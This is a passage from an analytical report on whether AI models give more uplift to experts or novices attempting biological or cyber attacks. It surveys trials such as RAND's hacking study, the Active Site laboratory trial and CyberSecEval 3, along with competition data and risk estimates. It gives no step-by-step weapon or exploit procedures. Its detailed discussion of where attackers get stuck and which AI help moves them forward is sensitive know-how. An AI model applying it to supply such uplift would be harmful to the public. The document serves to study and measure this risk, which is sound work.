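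If the official account is correct, an expert working alone was willing and able to carry out a biological attack before any AI existed to help him. He already had the skill, material and equipment, so there was almost no gap left for AI to fill. The case is good evidence that some experts are dangerous, but it does little to show that partial outputs would make them much more so.

The case is also of limited use for the fifth premise, that experts do more damage. The letters caused far more disruption than the number of deaths suggests. They contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and one major sorting centre stayed shut for more than three years. But there is no comparable attack by a novice, so the case does not show whether an expert's success does five times as much harm as a novice's or a hundred times as much. In the earlier arithmetic, that difference was enough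 to change which group added more harm.

Very few experts want to kill large numbers of people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, the founder of a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, who thinks the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. The article says people with the motive rarely also have the biological expertise and resources. It suggests widespread access to AI could narrow the gap between motive and skill, but that is an argument for worrying about motivated people without training.

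A few hostile experts can still matter if each does enough damage, although Kim's critics reply that novices vastly outnumber them. A group can also recruit people who did not start out with violent aims. Bleek describes how Aum's inner circle moved gradually from concealing an accidental death to murder and then to attacks on the public. Each crime made the next easier to commit and the group harder to leave. A count of the scientists who want to commit mass murder today would therefore miss some whom a group like Aum might draw in.

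### Does expert uplift come first?

Kim also argues that when a model gets better at biology, experts benefit first because they can ask the right questions and judge the answers. Novices benefit only once the model can guide them through nearly every step. Expert uplift would therefore give earlier warning than novice uplift. If regulators and companies act only after a trial shows that novices can succeed, models might already have been helping experts for years.

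The ten-step model from the previous section gives broadly similar results. Suppose a warning goes off when AI raises a group's chance of finishing by at least five percentage points. For experts, it goes off when the AI covers three steps, and for novices only when it covers eight. If the AI covers every step but makes mistakes, the warning goes off at about 56% accuracy for experts who can repair most of them and at about 71% for novices.

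However, the order depends on the measure. Relative uplift in that model is always larger for the novice, so novices would cross a threshold based on it first. But when the AI covers one step, the novice's chance of success rises from 6 in a million to 19 in a million, which no trial of realistic size could detect. Researchers counting successful participants would therefore probably see Kim's order.

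Whether partial outputs help experts most also depends on experts catching the AI's mistakes. In the earlier example, the AI has an 80% chance of success on each step, and an expert who cannot repair its errors does better to ignore it. A novice who followed it through all ten steps would succeed about 11% of the time, so novices would benefit before experts.

Skill with AI is separate from skill in biology, which makes it even less clear who gains most. Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, notes in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, even though images might have helped with troubleshooting. An experienced biologist could easily fail to upload images too, while a student who uses AI every day might not.

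Even if experts gain first, nobody has measured how far ahead they are. A lead of several years would make expert uplift a valuable warning, but a lead of a few months would leave little time to act on it. Expert uplift could also cause false alarms. AI companies want their models to speed up the work of ordinary scientists, so experts may see uplift on general laboratory tasks long before anyone gets much help with a weapon. A useful early-warning test would have to cover the steps where capable attackers are likely to get stuck.

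### Comparing each expert with themselves

Expert uplift is harder to measure than novice uplift, partly because experts differ so much. Active Site could define a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience and divide the participants at random. Kim contrasts a postdoctoral researcher who has grown cells for three years with a senior scientist who has spent twenty years in virology. Both count as experts, but if one small group happened to include more such senior scientists, its results could look better for reasons unrelated to AI.

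Kim proposes a crossover design, in which each expert completes one task with only the internet and another of similar difficulty with AI as well. Half of the experts use AI for the first task and half for the second, so that practice or tiredness does not systematically favour either condition. Researchers then compare each expert's two results. She would also group participants by degree and years of experience, so that a study could report, for instance, how much time AI saves researchers who are two to five years past their doctorate.

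Testing every expert under both conditions can give a much more precise estimate of uplift than splitting the experts into two groups. Suppose lasting differences in skill make experts' scores on a 100-point task vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each expert's own score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10. If researchers split 40 experts into two groups of 20, the standard error of the estimated uplift (the typical size of its chance error) is about 7.1 points. If all 40 work under both conditions, it is about 2.2 points. The two-group design would need 400 experts to match that. The calculation assumes that AI helps every expert equally and that nothing carries over between tasks.

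An expert who uses AI first may learn something from it and then do better on the internet-only task, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Reversing the order for half of the participants does not fully correct for this carry-over, because those who start with only the internet have not yet learned anything from the AI. The two tasks also have to be equally hard and different enough that solving one does not give away the other.

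A trial that stops participants from contacting other people could overstate how much AI helps, particularly for experts, who might otherwise have asked a colleague. Active Site blocked email and messaging and did not let participants post questions on forums. Kim would let both groups use every realistic tool and give only one of them AI. However, the restricted version might be more realistic for an attacker working in secret.

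A crossover trial would leave other practical problems unsolved. In the METR post, Righetti says that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Research with possible harmful uses also needs closer oversight. Setting up the novice trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti therefore wants researchers to start piloting expert studies now. If they wait until a model looks dangerous, the results may arrive too late to give the early warning Kim has in mind.

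## Why might partial outputs help novices most?

A reader who replied to Kim's post said novices are more worrying because there are far more of them. Another part of the wider argument is that AI is best at the early steps, which experts have already mastered and novices have not, and that someone who gets started may learn enough to continue. A further concern is that people who gain a dangerous ability without training miss the professional norms that training usually teaches.

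### Getting started

A beginner often doesn't know which approach to take, what to buy or what to do first. An expert already knows, so an AI that explains these things saves the expert little. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, told Transformer that typing a question and getting all the information synthesised is starkly different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. According to Righetti, AI systems can already explain a laboratory protocol to a layperson, warn of common points of failure and suggest alternative routes. RAND's hacking trial also measured gains in the early stages.

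An early gain may not lead to success. In the Active Site trial, novices with AI asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to finish. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, judged that AI lowers barriers and widens the range of people who might pose a biological threat, but is highly unlikely to give an unskilled person dramatic capabilities. Both can be true if the people who become a threat with AI's help are mostly those who were already close to succeeding. MITRE made this judgement two years ago, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

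Early progress might matter more if it stops people from giving up. Righetti estimates that about 32% of the people willing to spend a month trying to make a biological weapon would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Many would probably stop because easier weapons exist. In a survey of biosecurity experts and experienced forecasters, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Most successes would therefore come from the few who persist.

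Suppose early progress persuaded half of the graduates who would have quit between three and six months to stay for at least six. On these figures, the chance of success among everyone who started would rise from about 0.97% to 1.18%, a relative increase of just over a fifth, even if the AI gave no help with the hard steps. This assumes that the extra months cause the extra success. People who persist for a year may be more able to begin with, in which case the graduates persuaded to stay would succeed less often than they do.

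The idea that novices learn from the AI as they go has less support. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched cybercrime forums for discussions of AI between November 2022 and December 2025, and later added data up to July 2026. They found almost 98,000 threads and read about 3,200 of them closely. They saw no significant evidence that chatbots marketed for crime had helped beginners learn or build working tools. Newcomers valued the company and identity they found on the forums as much as the knowledge. One member complained that letting AI write routine code had quickly eroded their own skills. But the study covers only open forums, and someone who learned alone from an AI might never post on one.

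### Three hundred novices and a fifth of an expert

The reply to Kim's post assumes that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people if given the opportunity. That would be 300 of the 300 million Americans and 0.2 of the 200,000 people with biology PhDs. The first group is 1,500 times as large as the second, so the experts pose the greater threat only if each is more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The reply accepts that experts have better odds but doesn't estimate how much better.

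Righetti estimates that only about 0.05% of people without a science degree could make a virus in a laboratory without AI, compared with 20% of biology PhDs. They would then have to set up their own laboratory, obtain materials and avoid detection, which the experts would manage about 65% of the time and the novices 26%. Multiplying the two stages gives a 13% chance of success for an expert and 0.013% for a novice, a ratio of 1,000. If all 300 hostile Americans were novices of this kind, they would produce 0.039 expected successes, and the 0.2 experts would produce 0.026. The novices' total is still higher, but only by a factor of 1.5.

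That result assumes that intent is equally common in both groups. Righetti estimates that 0.3 in a million biology PhDs would spend at least a month trying to make such a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.01 in a million people without a science degree. Someone who works with viruses is more likely to think of using one. People may also be more willing to try if they expect three months of work and a 20% chance of success than if they expect a year of work and a 1% chance. If experts are 30 times as likely to try, they lead the novices by 20 to 1 in the example above.

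Wanting to do something given the opportunity is also very different from attempting it. At the lower rate, 300 million people would make about three attempts a year. These rates are highly uncertain. The range for biology PhDs alone runs from 0.03 to 3 in a million. Public records also miss plots that people abandoned or the police stopped quietly. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intended to use it.

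The table below uses the same report's central estimates to show how the hypothetical AI coach described earlier might change the balance. The last two rows are the products of each group's estimates, including the 65% and 26% chances of overcoming real-world obstacles.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, before AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
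| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, before AI (per million) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, with AI (per million) | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Share of expected successes, before AI | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of expected successes, with AI | 21% | 61% | 18% |

Experts account for most of the threat before AI but only about a fifth of it afterwards, so less skilled people do eventually outweigh them through greater numbers. But this AI gives far more than partial help, and science graduates, who are intermediate actors on the scale used here, gain the most from it. The number of people who could make a virus rises elevenfold, but the estimated chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try.

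### Ability without skill

Security expert Bruce Schneier gives another reason to worry about novices in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026). He distinguishes skill, which is what a person has learned to do, from ability, which is what they can get done. He writes that the two were the same for most of history, but that computers separated them and AI is widening the gap.

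Many doctors know how to poison someone without leaving a trace, but very few do it. Schneier attributes this to their long training, which instils a moral code as well as skill. A person who gets the same ability from an AI skips the training and so may never acquire that moral code. A reader of Schneier's essay suggested instead that training filters people out, because it takes years of self-control and teachers tend to fail students who seem dangerous. An AI would let people avoid that filter too.

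This seems to conflict with the estimate that biology PhDs are the group most likely to try, but both can be true if novices rarely try now because they expect to fail. Better AI would weaken that deterrent without giving novices the restraint that training provides, so their past behaviour would be a poor guide to their future behaviour. However, nobody has measured how much professional norms reduce attacks, and the suspect in the anthrax case was a trained scientist.

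The argument about norms is also weaker for partial outputs, because someone with half of an attack cannot yet carry it out. They still have to learn the rest or find help, which may bring them into contact with other people. In biology, those might be teachers and colleagues who would notice something wrong, but a novice hacker is more likely to end up on a criminal forum, where other members may encourage them.

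### Script kiddies had finished tools

Schneier compares today's novices with "script kiddies", an insulting name for people who attacked computers with tools they had not written and did not understand. He contrasts them with L0pht, a group of skilled hackers who told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He says the number of potential attackers grew once ready-made tools became widespread.

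The script kiddies' tools were complete, though. In the ten-step model, a working tool is like an AI that covers every step, and in that case the novice gains more than the expert anyway. A closer precedent for partial output would be a script with a missing function or a bug that the user had to fix.

The history in Hughes and colleagues' paper suggests that beginners needed help even with finished tools. Many of the tools for sale were hard to use, so a second market developed to help customers configure and operate them. Sellers then found that they made more money by selling the whole attack as a service. Beginners were apparently more profitable customers when they didn't have to operate the tools themselves.

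The same study found that low-skilled forum members got little use from AI-written code compared with ready-made scripts. One member explained that someone who doesn't know how code works can't tell which part has broken and will struggle even to ask the AI to fix it. From January 2026, forum members began using AI coding tools much more widely, but beginners kept complaining that they couldn't get useful results. This is fairly direct evidence against the novice view in hacking, at least for AI that writes code and leaves the user to make it work. An agent that carries out the whole attack would be much more like a ready-made script.

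The script kiddies of the 1990s offer some support for the idea that giving novices a start leads to further progress. Hughes and colleagues describe them as apprentices who began with other people's tools and developed skills over time. They do not say how many became capable hackers, and it may have been a small minority. It is also hard to know how much the tools contributed to the growth in attacks, because huge numbers of people and computers were coming online in the same years.

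### When the help runs out

In cybercrime, a novice who reaches a step the AI does not cover may be able to pay someone else to do it instead of learning the skill. Criminal groups specialise, and some sell access to systems they have already broken into or rent out networks of infected computers. This is a possible answer to the most obvious objection to the novice view, which is that novices stop at the first step the AI does not cover. But novices could buy these services before AI, so the services themselves are not uplift. Hiring someone for secret work on a biological virus is also harder, and the missing piece there may be months of laboratory practice.

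Novices may also fail to notice that a step is wrong, and so become more confident without becoming more capable. Hughes and colleagues report an exchange in which a forum member posted a guide to using AI-written code to hide malware from antivirus programs. A more experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, defenders would have a much easier job.

False confidence can still be dangerous. If it doubles the number of attempts and leaves the chance of success unchanged, the expected number of successful attacks also doubles. Failed attempts can do harm too. A clumsy intruder may damage a system without stealing anything. In biology, Righetti lists avoiding self-infection among the skills that take practice, and an accidental infection with a contagious virus could spread the same way as an attack.

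Each attempt gives the authorities a chance to catch the attacker. Righetti cites two studies of lone attackers, which found that 21% and 26% revealed specific details of their plans in advance. But a third study found that lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and arrest, so a novice may have years to fail and try again.

Novices who use the same AI are also likely to fail in the same way. A reader of Schneier's essay argued that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, because a given defence stops either all of them or none. Suppose 300 novices each have a 1 in 300 chance of success. The expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If they all depend on the same weakness, there is a 1 in 300 chance that everyone succeeds, and otherwise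 nobody does. Real attempts fall between these extremes, and a defender who can quickly find and fix the shared weakness has much less to fear from a large number of novices.

Many successful attacks by novices may together do less harm than one large attack by an expert, though this applies less to contagious viruses than to hacking. In online fraud, attackers also compete for the same victims. Hughes and colleagues found forum members complaining that AI had flooded their markets and made potential victims more suspicious, which lowered the return on each attempt. Under those conditions, novices who take up scamming later add much less harm than the first ones did.

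## What have trials in hacking found?

RAND's trial for UK AISI is the best evidence on hacking because it randomly assigned people at two skill levels to work with or without AI. Its results lean towards partial outputs helping novices most, but the estimates are rough. The participants also used chatbots, whereas the AI agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested later solved all of the trial's challenges.

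### Novices and technical participants in the RAND trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest could not. Both groups had eight hours for challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and they tried to complete three attack chains from start to finish.

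Most people in RAND's "technical" group are probably intermediate actors on the scale used here, because only some had a background in cybersecurity. The trial is therefore better suited to comparing novices' gains with those of moderately skilled people than with those of professionals.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains, so the groups' gains in completion could not be compared there. The estimates for finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

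A trial of this size is too small to measure the gap between uplifts of 18 and 5 points precisely. If the two skill groups were equally large, with about 39 people in each working with AI and 39 without, and about half of them finished, the margin of error on each group's uplift would be about 22 points either way. The margin on the difference between the two uplifts would be about 31 points, more than twice the 13-point difference that RAND observed. A trial would need roughly 1,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 13-point difference. Comparing the uplift of two groups takes far more participants than showing that AI helps at all.

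The technical participants may also have had less room to improve. If 80% of them could finish the easiest chain without AI, for example, their completion rate could rise by at most 20 percentage points, however good the AI was. A small gain on an easy task therefore doesn't rule out a larger gain on a task they find hard. The harder chains could have shown such a gain, but they were too hard for nearly everyone.

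AI also seemed to speed up novices more than technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although neither result was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would lower the AI group's average speed, and the 2.2 figure would understate how much AI speeds up a given novice.

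### Help with starting and help with finishing

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance across all the tasks. They think AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a chain has four questions. Without AI, half of the novices pass the first one, and 70% of those who reach each later question pass it. AI could either raise the pass rate on the first question to 80% and change nothing else, or raise the pass rate on every question by an eighth. The table shows the share of novices who get past each question.

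| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 35% | 25% | 17% |
| With onboarding help only | 80% | 56% | 39% | 27% |
| With execution help throughout | 56% | 44% | 35% | 27% |

Both kinds of help raise the share of people who finish from 17% to 27%. Onboarding help produces a 30-point lead at the first question, but the lead shrinks to 10 points by the end because the extra starters drop out at the usual rate. With execution help, the lead starts at 6 points and grows to 10. RAND's results look more like the onboarding row.

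An early lead matters less when the rest of the chain is harder. If only 10% of novices passed each later question in the example, the same onboarding help would raise the share who finish from 0.05% to 0.08%, so almost all of the early gain would disappear before the end. This could explain why help with the opening questions did not lead to finished attacks on the harder chains.

Part of this pattern could arise because few novices reached the later questions. If so, the trial had little chance of detecting any help there, and the measured uplift would be concentrated at the start even if the AI was equally useful throughout. Distinguishing this from a real difference in the AI's usefulness would require some novices to start halfway along the chain, with the earlier steps already done.

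It also matters whether the AI gave novices skill or motivation. Skill at the first step may be of little use at the fifth, but novices who feel they are making progress may keep trying at every step. RAND advises companies' security teams to prepare for attackers who persist longer because of AI. In the earlier estimates for biology, persistence alone raised the chance of success by about a fifth. But the hacking trial does not show how much of the early gain came from motivation.

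The trial also cannot show how many people would take up hacking because of AI, since everyone in it had already agreed to take part and been given a task. "Onboarding" here means getting further with the first questions, whereas the concern about novices is largely about people who would otherwise never have started.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a much smaller study, followed one computer science student for almost a year as she learned to solve hacking puzzles with an AI agent framework. She had worked in operating computer systems for about six years but had almost no security experience. Schachner and Wachter concluded that the AI made starting easier by giving her an overview, a structure and guidance. They compared her results on five competition challenges with survey answers from 29 people who had tried that competition's challenges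 without the framework. Only about a fifth of those people called themselves beginners, so the comparison does not show how a similar novice would have done without it. The student was also one of the two authors, and the study illustrates how AI might help a novice get started more than it tests whether it does.

Schachner and Wachter also cite a programming study in which people who used AI for tasks that required a new skill learned less of that skill and saved little time. If the same is true of hacking, a novice could get through the first steps with AI and be no better prepared for the steps it does not cover.

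### How far 38 novices got with AI-written code

The clearest sign that incomplete help can move novices forward comes from *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a workshop paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. They designed eight hacking tasks that a low-skilled attacker with few resources might realistically try, and split each into steps that experts checked for feasibility. They then compared novices who had AI-generated code with novices who had only the internet.

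The 38 participants made 101 attempts in total. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), so the data are compatible with almost no benefit and with nearly two extra steps. That average could come from most people getting one step further, or from a few getting several steps further and the rest gaining nothing. These outcomes would be very different if the last step does the damage.

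A second analysis, which combined the results of the eight tasks, was less conclusive. It used the common-language effect size, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one group does better than a randomly chosen person from the other. A value of 0.5 means that the groups do equally well. The estimate was 0.59, but the interval ran from 0.46 to 0.72, which includes 0.5. Che and colleagues think that eight tasks were probably too few to detect an effect.

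The two results are reasonably consistent. The group with code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and the tasks were independent, that group would come out ahead in at least seven tasks about 3.5% of the time. The same people attempted several tasks, so the tasks were not fully independent and the evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests. The code probably helped on these tasks, but it is much less certain to help by a similar amount on others.

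Weaker participants seemed to benefit more. Among people who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. AI may have made up for missing skill, but luck could produce a similar result. The 38 people made 101 attempts, fewer than three each on average, so some would have scored badly because of an unlucky task or a bad hour.

If half of the variation in people's scores comes from skill and half from luck, two people who score 20 points apart on one test will on average score only 10 points apart on the next. The gap shrinks even without AI because luck does not carry over. This effect, called regression to the mean, would inflate the 47% if the researchers ranked people by the same scores they then compared. Ranking people by a separate, earlier test avoids the problem.

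The study also seems to conflict with what Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums, where beginners often couldn't get AI-written code to work. One reason may be that most of the models in the experiment produced functionally complete code, which leaves a novice less to repair than a fragment would. Its results may therefore apply more to nearly finished tools than to badly incomplete ones. The participants also worked on tasks that experts had already found feasible, while a beginner on a forum may be attempting something that will never work.

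All the participants were novices, so the study can't show whether experts would have gained more from the same code.

### What happened when professionals took part

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tested 62 Meta employees with the company's own model, Llama 3 405B, which is now far behind the best models. The 31 experts had backgrounds such as professional security testing, hacking competitions or recognised certificates. The other 31 counted as novices, but they were technical people who knew how to use a Linux terminal, so many would be intermediate actors in this report.

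Each person spent an hour attacking one computer using a search engine, then an hour attacking another using a search engine and the model. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: finding out what was running on the target, identifying a weakness, getting in, and taking full control.

The novices completed 32 phases in the first hour and 39 in the second, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer in the second hour than in the first. Neither change was statistically significant. If the model had made no difference, chance would still have produced a change at least this large about a third of the time for the novices (p = 0.34) and about three-quarters of the time for the experts (p = 0.75). Where people reached the same phase in both hours, the novices were an average of 9 minutes 12 seconds faster per phase in the second hour, and the experts were 1 minute 44 seconds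 faster.

Even the novices' average rose by only about a quarter of a phase, from 1.03 to 1.26 out of four. No novice completed all four phases in either hour, although both computers came from the easier end of the training site's difficulty scale.

The main weakness of the design is that participants always worked without the model first and with it second. The researchers randomised which computer each person attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the two should not have biased the result. But by the second hour everyone had practised on a similar problem. If that practice helped seven of the 31 novices each complete one more phase, it would account for the whole increase. Experts have less to learn from an hour of practice, so practice alone could make novices seem to benefit more from the model.

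Other effects may have biased the results against the model. Some sessions ran late, which could have put participants under more time pressure in the second hour. One participant let the model finish its long answers because the researchers were watching. The crossover design that Kim proposed for biology would have dealt with some of these problems.

The experts' comments are more informative than their scores. One found the model good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. It helped with planning, which an experienced hacker can already do, but not with finding exploits, where help might have been valuable. Even an expert who can fill the gaps in a partial output won't find it useful if it covers only what they already know.

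People were also poor judges of how much the model had helped them. Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts said that they learned faster or more efficiently with it. But there was almost no correlation (0.04) between the time a person saved and their rating of how far the model had helped them reach their goals. If Wan and colleagues had only asked participants whether AI had helped them, they would have missed this mismatch and might have reported a considerable benefit, especially for novices.

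### One competition, two opposite conclusions

Hack The Box, the training company, collected a much larger set of results at NeuroGrid, a three-day competition in November 2025 with 36 hacking challenges in nine fields. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, and gives the AI teams' advantage at several levels of the rankings.

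| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.43 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | – |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.86 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

The speed figures cover only teams that solved the challenge in question. At higher ranks, AI teams have a smaller advantage in solving challenges and a larger one in speed. AI therefore appears to help weak teams most if judged by the middle column, but strong teams most if judged by the last.

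The press reported both conclusions. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, emphasised that experienced teams became more productive while weaker ones struggled. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gave more prominence to the solve rate and included a chart that, according to its caption, shows the AI advantage narrowing as human expertise increases. Hack The Box put the speed of elite teams in the headline of its own press release, but wrote below it that AI "levels the playing field".

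The vendor's figures show AI teams were 43% faster on average across all the teams that solved challenges, while Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower on average. The 12.5% slowdown mentioned earlier applies only to lower-performing teams. The top AI teams were probably faster, since their measured advantage is large, but the data don't clearly show whether ordinary teams were faster or slower with AI.

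A deeper problem with the comparison is that no team competed both with and without AI. Teams chose which competition to enter, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Of the 958 human teams that attempted a challenge, 517 solved none, compared with 33 of the 120 AI teams. Some of those human teams may have been beginners having a quick look, whereas connecting an AI agent to the competition takes preparation, which suggests a serious entrant.

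The AI teams' lead is considerably smaller when teams that solved nothing are left out. Among the remaining teams, Hack The Box gives solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7. This is not directly comparable with the overall figure of 3.2, which the company calculated by averaging the ratios for each challenge. The press release also gives the same two percentages for the top teams, which is another reason for caution.

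Averaging this way gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. Suppose 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 6% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 1.5 and 6, which average 3.75. But if every team attempts both, the average AI team solves only about 1.6 times as many challenges as the average human team.

The AI teams' advantage over human teams was larger on the very easy challenges in percentage points, but larger on the easy ones as a ratio. AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and human teams solved 19.1%, a difference of 23.5 points and a ratio of 2.2. On the easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a difference of 14.2 points and a ratio of 3.4. The smaller ratio among elite teams therefore does not show that AI added fewer solved challenges there. The ratio was bound to shrink somewhat, because it has to approach 1 as human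 teams approach a perfect score. If the best human teams solve 60% of the challenges, no AI team can do more than 1.67 times as well.

The elite AI teams were not necessarily made up of elite hackers using an assistant. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent called BoxPwnr that came fifth among the AI teams. It captured 38 of 45 flags (the hidden pieces of text that prove a challenge has been solved). Its developer says he solved nothing by hand. He started the agents, noticed when they stopped and prompted them to try something else. At one point he ran challenges on six machines in parallel, which a single human competitor could not do.

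Much of the developer's skill lay in choosing and running AI systems. A free model solved eight challenges, and stronger models in the same system solved ten more. He made more progress by switching to other coding agents, and regretted waiting until the last day to use one of them, which then solved two hard and two medium challenges. His account suggests that the top AI teams' speed depended on the quality of their agents, their budgets and the number of machines they ran, as well as any knowledge of hacking.

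If Hack The Box ranked the AI and human teams separately, the top 5% would contain only about six AI teams, including BoxPwnr. The figures of 1.69 and 4.1 would then depend on a handful of entrants. The best human team still solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

Skill and AI use were closely linked in a later competition, Hack The Box's 2026 event. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 54 teams had designated AI agent accounts, and 33 of those teams finished in the top 100. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had agents. Hack The Box does not claim that the agents caused these rankings. Strong teams had already made AI part of their work, so some of any difference in results between teams with and without AI would come from existing skill.

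This pattern still matters for threat models. If the most capable attackers are also the quickest to adopt AI, they may benefit first, even where a novice would gain more from the same tool.

### Steps, completions and speed

Sorting the results by what the researchers measured removes some of the apparent disagreement.

| Source | Steps reached | Full completion | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Novices gained most on the first questions | On the easiest chain, 18 points more for novices and 5 for technical participants; almost nobody finished the harder ones | 2.2 times faster for novices and 1.4 for technical participants, among those who finished |
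| Che and colleagues | 0.88 more steps for novices | – | – |
| Wan and colleagues | 22% more phases for novices, 6% fewer for experts | No novice finished, with or without AI | 9 min 12 s saved per phase for novices, 1 min 44 s for experts |
| Hack The Box | – | Challenges solved: 3.2 times the human rate overall, 1.69 times in the top 5% | 1.43 times as fast overall, 4.1 times in the top 5% |

The evidence on steps reached favours the novice view. Novices got further with AI in all three trials, though only Che and colleagues reported a clear effect. Experts got no further with AI in the one trial that included them. But, as the expert view holds, an extra step is worth less to a novice who then gets stuck than to someone who can do the rest. None of these trials followed people long enough to see whether the novices who got further eventually finished.

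Full completion is a closer measure of danger, and neither view fits those results well. In the ten-step model, the more skilled person had the larger absolute uplift until the AI covered the last step. On RAND's easiest chain, novices had the larger uplift, perhaps because the chatbots covered nearly everything they needed or because technical participants could already finish it. On the harder chains, RAND's technical participants almost never turned partial help into a finished attack. The expert view would predict that more skilled people could do so, but most of these participants were not experts. Meta's experts had a weak model, easy targets and only an hour. None of the trials tested the main case behind the expert view, in which a professional gets partial help with an attack that is difficult even for them.

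The results for speed conflict. Novices saved more time in both trials that measured it, while the elite teams had by far the largest advantage at NeuroGrid. The type of AI may explain part of the conflict. A chatbot saves a beginner from searching for basic information, but the user still types every command. Someone who knows how to run many agents at once can save much more time. Selection could explain the rest, since the fastest teams may also have had the best agents.

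Saving time can help an attacker with many targets a great deal, even if experts gain little else from AI, as the novice view holds. In the ten-step example, 10 experts who each made one attempt without AI would expect about 3.5 successes in total. If AI let them work four times as fast without changing their chance of success, they could expect about 14 in the same period. That gain of 10.5 would exceed the 5.9 successes that 1,000 novices add when the AI covers six of the ten steps. The comparison assumes that the experts use all the time they save for further attacks and that the novices do not speed up as well.

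## What have trials in biology found?

The hacking trials were too short to show whether novices who get further with AI eventually finish. The longest test of this so far is Active Site's eight-week biology trial of 153 novices, in which Hong and colleagues found that people with AI got through more steps but were no more likely to complete the core tasks. Novices gain far more from AI in written and computer-based tests than they did in this trial. Few trials have included experts, and apparently none of those took place in a laboratory.

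### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Its five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core series: growing cells, molecular cloning and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Participants had a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The AI group used the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

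OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Righetti's post for METR. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the laboratory results therefore surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect.

In the trial, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence (P = 0.759). The table shows how many people in each group succeeded at each task and how many reached a milestone on the way.

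| Task | Milestone, with AI | Milestone, internet only | Success, with AI | Success, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | – | – | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Growing cells | 75.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Producing the virus | 13.0% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Measuring RNA | 18.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% | 6.6% |

For virus production, more people in the AI group passed the final test than reached the milestone, which was possible because the two measured different things.

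The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference was closest to significance for growing cells (P = 0.059), which the AI group managed about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI grew the cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). These P values come from one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, so even the 0.025 result is borderline.

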